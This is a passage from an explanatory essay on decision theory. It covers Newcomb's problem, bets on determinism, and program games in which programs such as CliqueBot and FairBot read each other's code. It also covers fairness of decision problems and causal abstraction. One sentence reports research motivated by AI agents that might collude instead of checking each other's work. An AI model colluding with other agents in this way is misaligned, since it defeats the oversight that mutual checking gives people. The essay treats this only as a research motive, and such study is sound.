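Together these imply that b + f is less than zero, which is impossible for probabilities. The proof applies to every theory that values an act by its expected outcome on the supposition that one performs it. EDT is one of these theories, but the result does not count against it, because EDT recommends raising your hand in both problems.

### Ways out for CDT

Elga lists several responses without choosing one. A follower of CDT could say that her choice influences the laws, which is easier to accept if laws merely summarise what happens. She could say that the past depends on her choice. She could also hold the laws fixed when she bets on the laws and the past fixed when she bets on the past, but she would then need a rule for problems that combine the two.

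Williamson and Sandgren, in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, blame the standard account of counterfactuals, on which the laws would have been different if you had acted differently. One of their repairs allows impossible worlds, in which you act differently although the past and the laws stay the same. Gallow, in *Decision and foreknowledge*, also traces some puzzles about choosers with foreknowledge to theories of supposition rather than to CDT. Elga counts Schwarz's *Decision-making under determinism* among the proposals that use impossible worlds. Schwarz has criticised FDT for asking choosers to suppose the impossible, but CDT may need to do something similar if determinism is true.

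James Joyce answers Ahmed that if D is true, you face no real decision, since one of your two acts is impossible. He therefore evaluates both acts on the assumption that D is false. Ahmed assumes that you can face a real decision even if D is true. *Causal Decision Theory is false* adopts soft determinism, on which the bettor acts freely even though the past and the laws determine what she does.

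Kment objects to Joyce with a further bet. Betting on determinism wins $1 million if determinism is true and nothing if it is false. Betting against it loses $1 million if determinism is true and wins $1 if it is false. By Joyce's reasoning, someone who is nearly certain of determinism should ignore the possibility that it is true and bet against it to win the dollar. This objection is strong because a theory of choice should not require people to ignore what they think is almost certainly true.

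### Fusco's defence

Fusco (2023), in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, treats the laws as a very accurate predictor. As a follower of CDT becomes surer of what she will do, she also becomes surer that the predictor predicted it. Fusco accepts that the agent may begin Elga's two problems with the same credences. But because the prizes differ, her credences may change differently before she acts. Elga's proof would then not apply, because it assumes the same credences in both problems.

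Fusco illustrates this with someone who lives in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can take a free bus to Secaucus. A very good predictor has left $10 in Hoboken if she expected him to stay, or $15 in Secaucus if she expected him to go. If he is 75 per cent confident that she expected him to stay, CDT values staying at $7.50 and going at $3.75. As he settles on staying, he becomes more confident that the $10 is there. In a second problem, another predictor has put $20 in his bank account if she expected him to stay, and he can collect $5 in Secaucus whatever she expected. Here CDT recommends going. He starts with the same credences in both problems but ends up with opposite beliefs about what the predictor expected.

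Fusco argues that, in the same way, a woman betting on the laws can become more confident that she will raise her hand, and therefore that D predicted this and the bet will pay. In *Newcomb on the past*, keeping her hand down looks better throughout. If she faces both problems at once, she adds the payoffs together, and keeping her hand down still dominates only if the small prize is worth more than the bet on D.

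This does not seem to be enough, because Elga's algebra applies to any credences, including her final ones. Suppose she has become certain that she will raise her hand, and is 90 per cent confident of D. She is then at least 90 per cent confident of H. If she holds the past fixed and supposes that she keeps her hand down, D is false whenever H is true, so denying D looks at least as good as endorsing it. She could hold the laws fixed instead, but with the same credences she would then prefer to raise her hand in *Newcomb on the past*.

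The New Jersey problems do not create this conflict. At 75 per cent, CDT recommends staying in the first and going in the second without any change in credence, because a human predictor could have been wrong. If D is true, however, its predictions cannot be wrong. Fusco's comparison between laws and predictors fails on this point, and Elga's proof depends on the difference.

### Kment's weighted theory

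Kment gives up the claim that two-boxing is always right. He thinks a chooser should hold fixed everything her decision does not affect, including the past and the laws of nature, and then evaluate each act on the assumption that these facts leave it open to her.

If the facts beyond her influence determine her choice, they leave one-boxing open only if she will in fact one-box. Assuming that it is open therefore tells her as much as learning that she will do it, and Kment's theory agrees with EDT. If the facts do not determine her choice, both acts are open, the assumption tells her nothing new, and his theory agrees with CDT. When she is unsure, she takes a weighted average:

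Kment's value of A = w × V(A) + (1 − w) × U(A)

Here w is her credence that the facts determine her choice, given that they do not rule out A. V(A) is the value EDT gives A if the facts determine her choice, and U(A) is the value CDT gives A if they do not.

Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time about each act, and the chooser thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. She gives a probability of 25 per cent to facts that determine her to take one box, 25 per cent to facts that determine her to take both, and 50 per cent to facts that determine neither. One-boxing is open to her in the first and third cases, which have a total probability of 75 per cent. So w is 25/75, or one third, and it is the same for two-boxing. The values are

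one-boxing: 1/3 × $990,000 + 2/3 × $500,000 = $663,333

two-boxing: 1/3 × $11,000 + 2/3 × $501,000 = $337,667

She should take one box. If the other figures stay the same, and both acts are equally likely given that her choice is determined, she should do so whenever her credence that it is determined exceeds 2/981, or about 0.2 per cent, and few people can rule out determinism confidently enough to be below that threshold.

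Kment's theory also recommends keeping your hand down in Ahmed's bet on the past, but it does not always favour the more probable theory in a bet on the laws. In one of his examples, there is a 60 per cent chance that a deterministic law L holds and it is determined that you will deny it, a 10 per cent chance that L holds and it is determined that you will assert it, and a 30 per cent chance that L is false and your choice is undetermined. L is therefore 70 per cent likely to be true. Yet among the cases that leave asserting L open, L is true with probability 10/40, or 1/4, while among those that leave denying L open, it is false with probability 30/90, or 1/3. The second probability is higher, so Kment's theory recommends denying L. He finds this plausible on reflection, but it gives up some of the intuitive appeal that made bets on the laws a problem for CDT.

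A second difficulty is that the values Kment's theory assigns to the acts can jump suddenly. Suppose the chooser is certain that the past fixes the chance of whichever act she will probably choose at 99 per cent, then 99.9 per cent, then 99.99 per cent. If she still thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty, the theory values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000 every time. Once she becomes certain that the past determines her choice completely, the values change to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment replies that the jump follows from assessing each act on the assumption that it is open, which he considers independently reasonable. This explains the source of the jump, but gives little help to someone who wonders why a last hundredth of a per cent, which she could never detect, should change the comparison between the acts by nearly $1 million.

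If Kment is right, the rational choice depends on what the chooser believes about whether her choice is determined, as well as on the predictor's accuracy and the stipulation that the choice does not affect the box. If she is certain that her choice is determined, she should take one box whether the predictor deduces her choice from the laws of nature or relies on statistics, provided it is equally accurate about each act given everything she knows. Learning that the predictor deduces her choice from the laws matters because she can then infer that her choice is determined.

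The theory therefore has consequences even where there is no predictor. In the smoking lesion problem, it would require a woman who was certain of determinism and considered herself typical to refrain from smoking, unless the tickle defence applied. If she became certain that her choice was undetermined, the theory would require her to smoke. It is hard to believe that she must settle whether physics is deterministic before deciding whether to have a harmless cigarette.

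## Programs that read each other's code

One computer program can read the source code that determines what another will do, although nobody can read the whole past to find out what a person will choose. In a *program game*, each player submits a program to choose for her, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing. As with Lewis's prisoners, each side is both a chooser and a predictor, but here anyone who reads the code can see how the prediction works.

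The payoffs below come from *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). The first number in each pair is your payoff.

| | The other program cooperates | The other program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Your program cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Your program defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so self-interested players who chose acts directly would both defect and get 1. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither player could get more by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004, though Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard had studied such games in the 1980s. Some program equilibria lead to cooperation, but how easily that cooperation breaks down depends on how the programs read each other.

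### Comparing texts

The simplest cooperative program compares the opponent's text with its own, cooperates if they are identical and otherwise defects. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Two copies playing each other get 3 each. A player who replaced her copy with any other program would face a defector and get at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

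Suppose one player adds a comment line, a note for human readers that the computer ignores. Each program finds that the other's text differs from its own, so both defect and each player gets 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016), by Andrew Critch, uses this example to show how fragile the equilibrium is. In an interview on episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (2026), Oesterheld adds that an extra space would have the same effect, as would writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" instead of "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect".

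The interviewer, Daniel Filan, points out that two such programs behave slightly differently, since each cooperates with its own text and defects against the other's. This difference disappears if the commented program compares its opponents with the original text instead of its own. It then does what the original does against every opponent. But when the two play each other, the commented program cooperates because its opponent's text matches, while the original defects because of the comment. The commented program gets 0, whereas the original gets 3 against a copy of itself.

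### Searching for a proof

FairBot, another program that Barasz and colleagues discuss, searches for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the axioms prove only truths, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, as Vladimir Slepnev showed using a 1955 theorem by the logician Martin Löb. The result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so mutual defection also looks consistent.

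Löb's theorem is about claims of the form "if S has a proof, then S is true". An axiom system that includes arithmetic can prove this claim about a statement S only if it can also prove S. Even a sound system therefore can't prove the claim about every statement. For example, if S is "0 = 1", the claim means that the system never proves 0 = 1, and so is consistent. As *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains, Löb's theorem then gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a system which proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

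Suppose the original FairBot plays a copy of itself with an added comment line. Let A be the statement that the original cooperates, and B the statement that the copy cooperates.

1. If A has a proof, the commented FairBot finds it and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B has a proof, the original finds it and cooperates, so A is true.
3. Therefore, if "A and B" has a proof, "A and B" is true.

Line 3 can be proved from the axioms because it follows from the code of the two programs. By Löb's theorem, "A and B" itself can then be proved too. Each FairBot finds the proof it needs, so both players get 3. The argument doesn't depend on the comment. Barasz and colleagues point out that FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate, and that under certain conditions they do so even if they use different axioms.

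A real program cannot search through infinitely many proofs and then report that none of them worked, so it needs a limit on their length. Critch proved that two FairBots with such a limit still cooperate if the limit is high enough. But the limit can make FairBot treat two programs differently even though they behave identically. Suppose one opponent cooperates with everybody, and another does a long calculation first and cooperates if the result is even. The result is always even, so the second opponent always cooperates too, but the shortest proof of this is longer than FairBot's limit. FairBot therefore cooperates only with the first opponent, which gets 3, while the second gets 0.

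Even without a limit on its proof search, FairBot responds only to what it can prove about behaviour. Barasz and colleagues show that it treats two programs alike if the axioms can prove that they act alike against every opponent. But two programs might act alike even if no such proof exists.

### Running the opponent's program

A program could instead run its opponent's code to find out what the opponent will do. But if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and none finishes. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves this with a program that has a small probability ε of cooperating without simulating first. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move.

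Suppose that ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program. Yours has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once. If it doesn't, it runs the other player's program, which has a 10 per cent chance of cooperating at once and otherwise runs yours, and so on. The chain is certain to end, and contains ten runs on average, including the first. The last run cooperates and every earlier one copies it, so both programs always cooperate and you each get 3. Adding a comment changes nothing, because the computer skips comments when running the program.

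Oesterheld compares this program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Its occasional unconditional cooperation has a cost, because a program that always defects gets

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.3

on average. For any ε, the figure is 1 + 3ε. Defecting therefore pays better than cooperating if ε is more than 2/3. A smaller ε gives less away but makes the chain longer: at 0.01, the defector gets only 1.03, but the average chain contains 100 runs.

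The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* notes that long run times are a practical drawback of this method. Filan once entered a tournament that disqualified programs for running too long. Run time can also lead to different payoffs for programs that make the same choices. Suppose the simulating program waits one second for an answer and treats silence as defection. An opponent that always cooperates and answers immediately gets 3. If the opponent always cooperates but takes a minute to answer, the simulating program defects against it nine times in ten, and the opponent gets 0.3 on average.

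Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that FairBot and the simulating program cooperate with each other. If it can be proved that the simulating program will cooperate, FairBot finds the proof and cooperates. The simulating program then cooperates too, either outright or by copying FairBot. So if its cooperation is provable, it does cooperate, and Löb's theorem then implies that its cooperation is provable. CliqueBot never cooperates with either program. The table below gives the average payoff to the program in each row when ε is 0.1.

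| | Against CliqueBot | Against FairBot | Against the simulating program |
|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Simulating program | 0.9 | 3 | 3 |

### More players and less information

Simulation becomes harder with three players. If a program runs each of its two opponents with probability 0.9, every run starts 1.8 new ones on average, so the runs may never end. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, design simulating programs that achieve a much wider range of equilibria, particularly when all the programs can consult the same random numbers. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulating programs cannot achieve everything that programs like CliqueBot can by comparing texts, even though comparing texts is the most brittle of these methods. Tennenholtz had shown that comparing texts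 can sustain any possible outcome that gives each player more than the others could hold her down to.

In all these games, the programs receive the opponent's complete code. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) study what happens when they receive less. They are interested in AI agents that might collude instead of checking each other's work. In their model, each program receives a probability distribution over the programs that the opponent might have submitted. At one extreme, the distribution identifies the opponent's program with certainty. At the other, it is the same whatever the opponent submits, so the game is the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma. In their experiments, more information made more cooperation possible in equilibrium and led to more cooperation in an evolutionary model, where successful programs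 become more common.

Their model also suggests a remedy for the comment line. If two programs that differ only in their comments produce the same distribution, no opponent can treat them differently. But the distribution must still differ between programs that cooperate and programs that defect, or nobody can make her cooperation conditional on her opponent's. More information helps with this only if it is about what the opponent will do.

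Duclaux and colleagues also used Lean, a computer system for verifying proofs, to check their results about FairBot-like programs. They believe nobody had done this before for programs with a limit on proof length.

### Decision-determined problems

A player who loses 2 points because of a comment line has not reasoned badly about whether to cooperate. In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) tries to specify when a poor result does reflect on how someone decides. He calls a problem *decision-determined* if its payoffs depend on what the agent decides or would decide, and not on how she reaches the decision. The rules may involve chance but may not mention her genes, her name or her method of reasoning. In an *action-determined* problem, the rules may mention only acts she has already performed.

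Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined, but not the other way round. The problem is action-determined if the Being stocks the box after you announce your choice, and only decision-determined if he stocks it beforehand according to what you will choose. Yudkowsky argues that no theory does better than CDT in action-determined problems, but that some do better in problems that are only decision-determined. Nozick's version is neither, since his Being penalises anyone who chooses at random, even if she takes one box.

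A record of past results cannot establish that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week, and everyone who chose B was ill for a month. But B causes a month of illness only in people with one genotype. People with the other genotype would be ill for only a day, and by coincidence none of them has ever chosen B. A person who knows she has the second genotype should choose B, despite the past results. Yudkowsky therefore applies his definition to the mechanism that produces the payoffs. By this standard, a predictor that bases its predictions on hair colour does not create a decision-determined problem, however accurate it is.

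CliqueBot fails the test because it responds to an opponent's text. FairBot and the simulating program come closer to passing, but they also fail if their limits on proof length or running time make a difference.

### Fair problems

People who compare decision theories often say that a theory should do well in every *fair* problem, meaning one where it has no excuse for doing badly. Filan gives an example of an obviously unfair problem: someone works out which theory you follow, punches you if it is the wrong one, and otherwise gives you $1 million. He doubts that anyone has found a satisfactory general definition of fairness. Oesterheld thinks most people would agree that the payoffs should depend on how you behave, but that this condition is not enough.

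Barasz and colleagues describe two programs that help to explain why it is not enough. PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot gets 3. It defects against a program that always cooperates, so that program gets 0. Both opponents cooperate with PrudentBot, but their payoffs differ because of what they would do against a program that always defects, which neither of them is playing. Yudkowsky's definition excludes this because he allows the rules to mention only decisions that the agent actually faces at some point.

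TrollBot cooperates with a program only if it can prove that the program would cooperate with one that always defects. It therefore rewards programs for letting others exploit them, though it too responds only to behaviour. Barasz and colleagues prove that if two programs of FairBot's general type ever act differently against a third such program, some program of that type cooperates with one and defects against the other. So no program of this type does best against all the others, even though none responds to irrelevant details of the code.

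Barasz and colleagues suggest that nobody should expect to meet a TrollBot in practice, whereas an opponent that tries to predict whether you will cooperate is quite natural. They do not know how to make this distinction precise. Without a precise distinction, defenders of a theory can always claim that the problems in which it loses are unnatural.

### Whether Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality

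In a program game, the program a player submits influences what her opponent's program does, because that program reads hers before choosing. CDT therefore permits submitting FairBot. The theories disagree about an agent that is already running and has to choose. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) considers two identical deterministic agents, each of which knows that the other is its copy. Let p be the probability that the other agent cooperates. With the payoffs used above, CDT values cooperating at 3p and defecting at 3p + 1, so both agents defect and get 1 each. If they followed FDT, both would cooperate and get 3 each.

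Before the agent is copied, CDT would recommend reprogramming it to cooperate. After the copying, CDT recommends leaving both agents as they are, because reprogramming one does not cause any change in the other. Soares and Fallenstein count this as a defect in CDT. Its defenders can reply that the two recommendations concern different decisions, since only the earlier change would affect both agents.

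Gibbard and Harper defended two-boxing in a similar way. They argued that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich, but their wealth is no reason to think them rational. James Joyce illustrates the point with Rachel, who takes the extra $1,000, and Irene, who refuses it and is rich. Rachel can admit that she would like to be Irene's type without approving of Irene's choice, because she is wishing for Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Rachel's own options were nothing and $1,000, and she took the better one.

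Yudkowsky agrees that this excuse would hold for some predictors. Suppose a predictor hates the followers of a theory that favours one-boxing, finds out who they are and leaves their boxes empty. They do badly, but not because of their decisions, and everyone who faces this predictor should take both boxes. He argues that Newcomb's predictor has no such preference. Someone who takes one box only because "one" comes before "two" in the dictionary is as sure to get the million as someone who followed a theory.

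Whether this reply succeeds depends partly on how the predictor works. Suppose it finds out which theory each person follows and leaves the box empty for followers of CDT. It will be right about nearly all of them, since they nearly always take both boxes. But a follower of CDT who takes only one box because they suspect a hidden trapdoor will still find that box empty. This predictor penalises people for their theory, yet it could have the same record as one that simulates their choices. A defender of CDT can fairly complain about a predictor that penalises people for their theory, but needs a different argument about one that simulates their choices.

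One such argument is that we make decisions in order to bring about good effects through our actions. On this view, a predictor that rewards people for being disposed to decide in a certain way is like one that rewards them for believing that the sky is green. Yudkowsky answers with Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver who wants only to be paid tries to tell which passengers will pay on arrival, and he need not care whether they are rational or even regard them as people. This is a good answer to the charge that such problems are always contrived to reward irrationality, but it does not show that the passenger should pay once she is safely in the city, which is the point in dispute.

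Yudkowsky admits that a real driver would not create a purely decision-determined problem, because some honest people blush and some liars don't. He also accepts that CDT does well if drivers judge people only by their past acts, since a follower of CDT will then pay to protect her reputation. But he argues that if her face reveals even a little about what she will decide, CDT's calculation leaves something out.

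EDT may need the same defense as CDT in another case from Gibbard and Harper, where people open the opaque box before deciding whether to take the $1,000. Of a million people, 10,000 found $1 million in the box, and all but 100 of them left the $1,000, although both theories recommend taking it. FDT can recommend leaving the $1,000 if the prediction depended on what the chooser's function returns when she sees a full box. A follower of EDT who uses the wealth of one-boxers as a general argument against CDT must explain why the same argument does not count against EDT here.

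## What a description must preserve for the choice to come out right

People who agree on every fact in Newcomb's problem can still divide the possibilities differently, and the division can affect which option looks better. The usual table has one state in which the opaque box is full and one in which it is empty, and two-boxing does better by $1,000 in both. If the states are instead that the predictor is right and that it is wrong, two-boxing does better only in the state where the predictor is wrong.

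| | The predictor is right | The predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Neither option dominates in this table. If the predictor is right with probability 0.9 whichever option the chooser picks, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. Both tables describe the same boxes and prizes, so a theory that starts from a table of states needs a rule about which tables to use.

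### Savage, Jeffrey and Lewis on the choice of states

The statistician Leonard Savage set out the best-known theory of this kind in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). In his theory, an act assigns a consequence to each state of the world. The chooser gives each state a probability that is the same for every act, and picks the act with the highest average utility. Ideally, the states would settle everything she cares about for the rest of her life. Savage thought nobody could plan on that scale, and that people have to work with "small worlds", in which each state groups together many states of the full world. If she wants to cook one egg, two states may be enough, one where it is good and one where it is rotten. A world that included a dozen eggs would have 4,096 states, and the extra detail would rarely help her. Savage could not give a general rule for choosing a small world and left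 it to judgement and experience.

Both tables for Newcomb's problem are small worlds with two states. Savage's calculation is reliable only if the states are independent of the act, and each table satisfies a different version of that condition. In one table, the states are whether the box is full or empty. The act has no effect on this, but it is evidence about it. In the other, the states are whether the predictor is right or wrong. If the predictor is equally accurate for each act, the act is no evidence about this, since the probability that the predictor is right is 0.9 either way. But the act does affect whether the predictor is right. If the box is full, taking one box makes the prediction right and taking both makes it wrong.

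The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided the problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the classic statement of EDT. His formula weights each state by its probability given the act, and gives the same result for every way of dividing the possibilities. To see why, split a state S into two parts, S₁ and S₂. The value of an act in S is already an average of its values in the two parts, so

P(S | A) × V(A and S) = P(S₁ | A) × V(A and S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × V(A and S₂)

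and the total does not change. One-boxing is worth $900,000 in both tables, and would still be worth $900,000 if the states were "rain" and "no rain".

This freedom applies to how the chooser divides the possibilities, but not to which evidence she uses. A red-haired player who ignores her hair colour gets the wrong answer from EDT whether she divides the possibilities into "full" and "empty" or into "right" and "wrong".

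Lewis's 1981 version of CDT restricts the choice of states instead. They must be dependency hypotheses, so each has to specify how the outcome depends causally on what she does. When the boxes are already filled, "the predictor is right" does not qualify. Let q be the probability that the box is full. If she took one box, the predictor would be right with probability q, and if she took both, with probability 1 − q. These add up to 1, so they can't both be 0.9. If q is 0.9, for example, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and two-boxing is worth

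0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $1,001,000 = $901,000

The extra $1,000 reappears once the probabilities in the new table are the causal ones.

But the mechanism determines which table satisfies Lewis's requirement. In the earlier example, the Being waits for your announcement and then stocks the box, making a mistake one time in ten. Your choice affects the contents but not whether he makes a mistake. The states should therefore be "right" and "wrong" rather than "full" and "empty", and CDT recommends one-boxing, which has an expected payoff of $900,000, against $101,000 for two-boxing. Nobody can apply Lewis's rule to a predictor described only as "90 per cent accurate", because that description leaves out what your choice affects.

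His rule will not persuade a follower of EDT either. People can use it to choose a table only once they have accepted that causal dependence is what matters, and one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about that.

### Total cholesterol

Researchers who study causation have a similar problem when they replace several detailed variables with a single summary. *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues, 2017) discusses total cholesterol as an example. Doctors once thought that total blood cholesterol was important to the risk of heart disease, and tested this by giving patients different diets. Raising the total increased heart disease in some experiments and reduced it in others.

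Total cholesterol combines two kinds of cholesterol, LDL and HDL. On the current consensus, LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. Suppose, for simplicity, that each unit of LDL adds one point to a patient's risk score and each unit of HDL subtracts one. A diet that adds 20 units of either kind raises the total by 20, but the risk score rises by 20 points if the diet adds LDL and falls by 20 if it adds HDL. The effect of raising total cholesterol by 20 units is therefore undetermined until someone specifies how to raise it.

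Rubenstein and colleagues propose a test, called an exact transformation, for when a summary is safe. For any change we might make to the detailed system, we can work out the results in detail and then summarise them, or summarise the change first and work out the results from the summary alone. The summary passes if both routes always give the same probabilities, and if changes that can be combined in the detailed model can also be combined in the summary. Temperature is a familiar example that passes, since we can predict how heating a gas will affect its pressure without following each molecule. Total cholesterol fails because the same change in the total can have opposite results.

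Total cholesterol remains correlated with heart disease. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) constructs an example with this correlation and argues that drawing a causal arrow between the two in either direction would be wrong. A doctor could use total cholesterol to estimate who is likely to become ill, but not to choose a diet.

*Causal Models with Constraints* (2023) states the difficulty more exactly, using total cholesterol, the sum of LDL, HDL and VLDL. Suppose a patient has 120 units of LDL, 50 of HDL and 20 of VLDL, for a total of 190. We can't set the total to 210 and keep all three components fixed without contradiction, so at least one has to vary. If only LDL varies, it rises to 140, and if only HDL varies, it rises to 70.

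A similar constraint connects the three main facts in Newcomb's problem: which act the chooser picks, whether the box is full and whether the prediction is right. Any two of them determine the third. Suppose she is about to take one box, the box is full and the prediction is right. If she took both boxes instead and the box stayed full, the prediction would be wrong and she would get $1,001,000. If she took both and the prediction stayed right, the box would be empty and she would get $1,000. The two tables at the start of this section keep different facts fixed, and the accuracy figure does not determine which fact to keep fixed.

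### What counts as the same behaviour

Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, argue that Rubenstein and colleagues' test is too easy to pass. If two models each describe only one possible situation and allow no changes, each counts as an exact transformation of the other, even if they have nothing else in common, because we can pair their only outcomes. The display stuck on 7336 likewise passes as a calculator if the only sum anyone considers is 6288 + 1048. Beckers and Halpern therefore require the two models to correspond whatever probabilities we give to the background conditions.

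Beckers and Halpern show that even that is not enough, using two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. In one model, X₁ causes X₂ to take the same value. In the other, neither affects the other. Suppose we consider only changes that set X₁ in the first model and changes that set both variables to the same value in the second. Every such change leaves the two variables equal, so each model counts as a version of the other. Beckers and Halpern exclude this by requiring the pairing of changes to follow from the pairing of states. If X₁ means the same thing in both models, then setting X₁ alone in one must correspond to setting X₁ alone in the other.

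We can read X₁ as the choice and X₂ as the prediction. Cases where the two change together don't show whether the choice causes the prediction. We could tell by changing only the choice and seeing whether the prediction changes too. A follower of CDT considers this kind of change. A follower of FDT instead considers a change in the output of a function, which alters both the choice and the prediction if both depend on that function. So a summary can be safe for a follower of FDT but unsafe for a follower of CDT.

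Beckers and Halpern's election example also depends on which changes we consider. A campaign can show two advertisements to 99 voters, who belong to three groups of 33. Voters in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way, so a model can replace the individual votes with a total for each group. This works if the campaign can only decide which advertisements to run. If someone could also fix one person's vote, it would be unclear what change in the group totals this corresponded to. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026), which builds on their work, takes as its basic case a summary in which one may set any variable.

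A good summary makes the details it omits *conditionally irrelevant*, to use the philosopher James Woodward's term. Such details make a difference in general, but no further difference once we know the higher-level facts. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, argues that higher-level explanations can stand on their own to the extent that lower-level details are irrelevant in this way. For example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red will peck at a scarlet target. The exact colour matters, since the bird would ignore a green target. But once we know that the target is red, learning that it is scarlet does not help us predict or control the pecking. If the pigeon pecked only at scarlet, the shade would still matter after we knew the target was red.

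A predictor's material generally matters, because a pile of sand cannot predict anything. Once we know the predictor's procedure and how reliably the predictor carries it out, the material makes no further difference to what is in the box. It then matters only to a follower of CDT who wonders whether she is the simulated person. Knowing the predictor's record does not make its procedure irrelevant in the same way, because two predictors with the same record may differ in how they would respond if the chooser acted differently or if her decision function returned something else.

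### Treating two copies of a program as one agent

John Wentworth's forum post *Motivating Abstraction-First Decision Theory* applies a test of this kind to the chooser instead of the predictor. Two copies of a program run in the same environment, and the result depends on what both do. According to FDT, each should choose as if it were choosing for both. Wentworth tries to reach this conclusion another way, by asking when we may describe running code as an agent. Such a description keeps only the fact that the output maximises some objective, given the input. It omits the loops, the arithmetic and all other details of how the program finds that output.

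Wentworth counts a summary as valid if the details it omits from separate parts of a system are independent of each other, given what it keeps. Astronomers can treat distant stars as points with a mass, a position and a momentum because, once they know these for each star, the movement of hot gas inside one is no evidence about the gas inside another. The summary is still valid if two stars resemble each other by coincidence, as two dice might show the same number, but not if the omitted details are systematically correlated.

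Two copies of a program fail the test because they run the same code, so the details we omit from one are evidence about the details of the other. Wentworth concludes that treating one copy as a separate agent is a mistake. If the system made up of both copies and their source code maximises something, we can instead describe it as a single agent that chooses for both copies.

Wentworth admits that the proposal has two serious problems. First, the result depends only on what the copies do, not on how they compute it, so it is unclear why a correlation between their internal details should matter. He suggests that an agent does not know in advance what it will do, so it can use the similarity of the code as evidence about how similar the behaviour will be, but he isn't satisfied with this answer. Second, two programs with separate histories might come to compute the same function without any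 correlation between their details. His test would let us treat them as separate agents, but FDT would not, because subjunctive dependence requires only that they compute the same function. On this problem, Wentworth defers to Abram Demski, who has argued that we should be concerned with behaviour that is correlated for a reason, not with programs that merely happen to be identical.

The problem about internal details is the more damaging because it brings back the original dispute. Wentworth's test is about correlation, and a follower of CDT already accepts that her twin's choice is correlated with hers. She can agree that a description of one copy leaves out information about the other and still deny that this information gives her a reason to cooperate. The test shows that the description leaves out information needed for prediction, but not that this information matters to the choice.

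Wentworth adds that his approach would explain why agents sometimes randomise, since randomising may be necessary to make one copy's details independent of another's. If the copies toss separate coins, the results are independent, but the copies still share the code that sets the odds. There would still be a reason to treat them as one agent when they choose those odds.

### Adding the decision rule to the graph

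An ordinary causal graph of Newcomb's problem has variables for the choice, the prediction and the payoff. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) give each of these variables a *mechanism variable*, which represents the process that determines its value or probabilities. The mechanism variable for the choice is the chooser's decision rule. In their graph, arrows run from this rule to the predictor's process and from that process to the prediction.

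The three theories can then use the same graph in different ways. Let D be the act, U the payoff and r a decision rule. The theories evaluate

EDT: E(U | D = d, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(D = d), observations)

FDT: E(U | do(rule = r))

The CDT and FDT formulas work much as they do in Yudkowsky and Soares's graphs, except that the rule replaces the function's output. The added layer also explains the correlation EDT uses, because the act is evidence about the rule and the rule is evidence about the prediction.

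The formulas also differ in whether they include what the chooser has observed. MacDermott and colleagues call a theory *updateless* if it evaluates whole rules without taking her observations into account. This matters when both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one if it expects her to leave the $1,000 on seeing the million. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, a rule of leaving the $1,000 only when the million is there is worth

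0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

and a rule of always taking both is worth $11,000. FDT therefore recommends the first rule, while EDT and CDT, as in Gibbard and Harper's version, recommend taking everything once she sees the million.

An updateless theory can still treat copies differently from FDT. MacDermott and colleagues describe an updateless version of CDT that evaluates physical changes to the chooser's own rule. It recommends one-boxing in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because the predictor responds to that rule. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it recommends defecting, for the same reason as ordinary CDT. To reach cooperation, the chooser has to imagine a change in how the source code it shares with the copy works everywhere, which MacDermott and colleagues call a logical intervention. A description that is detailed enough for Newcomb's problem may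 therefore leave out something that matters in the Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy.

The extra layer also helps show whether a description is consistent. If a prediction depends on the act and the chooser sees the prediction before acting, the arrows form a loop, and a contrary chooser like Neal's can make every prediction wrong. There is no loop if the prediction depends on her rule, for example on what she would do if she saw a full box. MacDermott and colleagues propose that accurate predictions should always depend on the rule.

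### Three experiments on the predictor

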